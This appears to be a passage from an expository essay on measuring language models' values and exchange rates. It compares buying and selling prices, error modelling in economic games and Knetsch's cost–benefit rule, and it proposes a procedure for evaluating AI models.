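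Some of a model's dispositions carry over from one task to another. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models steer a drone, assign urgency to patients and invest money. They recorded how risky each model judged a situation to be and what it did. The models kept the same order from cautious to bold across the three tasks, except for Grok 4, which was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. This supports comparisons such as "model X is more cautious than model Y", but an exchange rate requires more than a ranking.

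### Separating what a model values from its mistakes

A choice can reflect a preference or an error, and a scale should measure only the preference. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to estimate the two together. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games with a scripted partner. Players contribute to a shared fund in one game, pay to avoid a collective loss in another, and draw on a resource that can run out in the third.

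Their formula values each outcome by the model's own earnings, the partner's earnings, the inequality between them and the effect on the environment. The weight on the environment divided by the weight on money works as an exchange rate, the number of tokens that one unit of environmental benefit is worth. The second part of the formula describes how the model turns values into actions. It allows for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last action, occasional random choices and general imprecision.

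It is hard to separate a model's precision from how much weight it gives to the difference between two actions. Suppose one action is better than another by 0.1 on the value scale. The formula predicts that the model takes the better action 88% of the time with a precision of 20, but only 62% with a precision of 5. A researcher who sees 62% could conclude either that the model is imprecise or that it gives little weight to the difference. Abels and colleagues address this by making the main weights add up to 1 and by using many scenarios that pull the model in different directions.

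They also gave the models 15 ordinary preference tests, in which the model divides money or chooses from a list. With no instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their own and the partner's earnings about equally in the tests. In the games, they gave almost no weight to the partner's earnings. They gave the environment a high weight in the tests and a much lower one in the games. The difference remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning doesn't explain it.

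A formula fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a formula that assumed the model would follow its instructions perfectly. This is some evidence that the values estimated from the games capture something real. But Abels and colleagues note that their method doesn't prove a unique split between preferences and mistakes.

To apply the same approach to prices, researchers would fit a single value per good and separate error rates for buying and selling questions, then check whether a gap remained. The formula would first need a reference point, because it currently has no term for reluctance to give something up. Such reluctance might otherwise appear as a habit of repeating the last action.

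### Which measure to use

The reasons for using only buying prices are partly practical. A buyer can't offer more than the budget or less than zero, so a few extreme answers can't dominate the average, and Alexander and Kling have shown how to check the answers without knowing the correct ones. Buying prices are also relevant to an assistant that spends a user's money. But they depend on how much money the prompt provides. When household income rose from $35,000 to $75,000, the values given by Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra grew at least as fast as income, while people's usually grow much more slowly. Buying prices can also miss an objection to doing harm. An assistant that would pay little to add a privacy safeguard but would refuse $1,000 to remove one would seem indifferent to privacy if judged only by its buying price.

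Selling prices would reveal that refusal. They are also closer to what a safety researcher may want to know, which is how much someone would have to offer before the model gave up a user's privacy or weakened a backup. But because no budget limits selling prices, protest responses can dominate the average and distort the exchange rate calculated from it. The prompt also has to establish convincingly that the model owns the item or is looking after it for a user.

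Reporting both prices as a range avoids having to choose between them. If the buying price of one thing is above the selling price of another, the first is worth more by either measure. But the highest and lowest exchange rates between two goods differ by a factor equal to the product of their WTA/WTP ratios. For A and B that factor is 2 × 8 = 16, so one A could be worth anywhere from a quarter of a B to four Bs. Even two goods with an ordinary ratio of 3 give a factor of 9. A range also suggests that a single true value lies between the two prices, and the weak correlation between people's buying and selling prices gives some reason to doubt this. When the gap is reversed, the range's lower bound is above its upper bound, so it can't be read this way.

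Choosing between a good and money, without being told it owns either, suits a respondent that owns nothing. These choices avoid the words "minimum" and "maximum", and both options leave the model equally rich. In the mug experiments, choosers' values were closer to buyers' than to sellers', so a scale built this way may resemble a buying scale. But real decisions usually have a starting point. When an assistant takes over an account whose privacy settings someone has already chosen, the exchange rate from these choices may not predict whether it would change them. A prompt that doesn't mention ownership isn't free of context either. Among the five contexts that Trhlik and colleagues compared, giving no context produced the second most divergent answers.

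Jack Knetsch, who ran the exchange test with mugs and chocolate, has argued for a different rule in cost–benefit analysis, which adds up the benefits and costs of a public project. The analyst should value what people gain by their buying prices and what they lose by their selling prices. Goods A and B show how much this matters:

| Project | Net value by WTP | Net value by WTA | Net value by Knetsch's rule |
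|---|---|---|---|
| Provide A, remove B | $10 − $5 = +$5 | $20 − $40 = −$20 | $10 − $40 = −$30 |
| Provide B, remove A | $5 − $10 = −$5 | $40 − $20 = +$20 | $5 − $20 = −$15 |

Buying prices favour the first project and selling prices favour the second. Knetsch's rule rejects both, as the people affected would if someone offered them the swap. The best argument for the rule is that it reflects how people feel about the actual change, but it also favours whatever already exists. If a government carried out the first project by mistake, the rule would reject the project that undoes it.

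The rule also requires agreement on the reference point. Cleaning an oily beach is a gain compared with its condition today, but it repairs a loss compared with its condition last year. Wording may easily change which reference point a model uses. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that seven models changed their advice when the same odds were presented as gains or as losses, and that the average change was just as large in conversational wording as in fixed templates. If a gap comes only from wording, anyone applying Knetsch's rule would mistake an arbitrary effect of the prompt for a difference in value.

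For models, it makes sense to let the size and pattern of the gap decide:

1. Build the scale from choices without ownership, in the kind of task the model will actually do, and use several menus with different prices.
2. For some of the goods, collect buying and selling prices as well, with the same final outcomes in both versions.
3. If selling prices are below buying prices, look for a cause in the wording before publishing any exchange rates, because the answers contradict each other.
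4. If the ratio WTA/WTP is about the same for all these goods, use the scale from the first step. Differences in the ratio of less than about 1.5 are probably too small to separate from the effects of context.
5. If the ratio clearly differs between goods, follow Knetsch and match the price to the decision. List every pair of goods whose order depends on the measure.

Suppose an assistant will pay up to $10 to add a privacy safeguard but will remove it only for $40 or more. A developer should use the $10 to predict whether the assistant will buy a more private plan for the user, and the $40 to predict whether it will accept a discount in return for the user's data.
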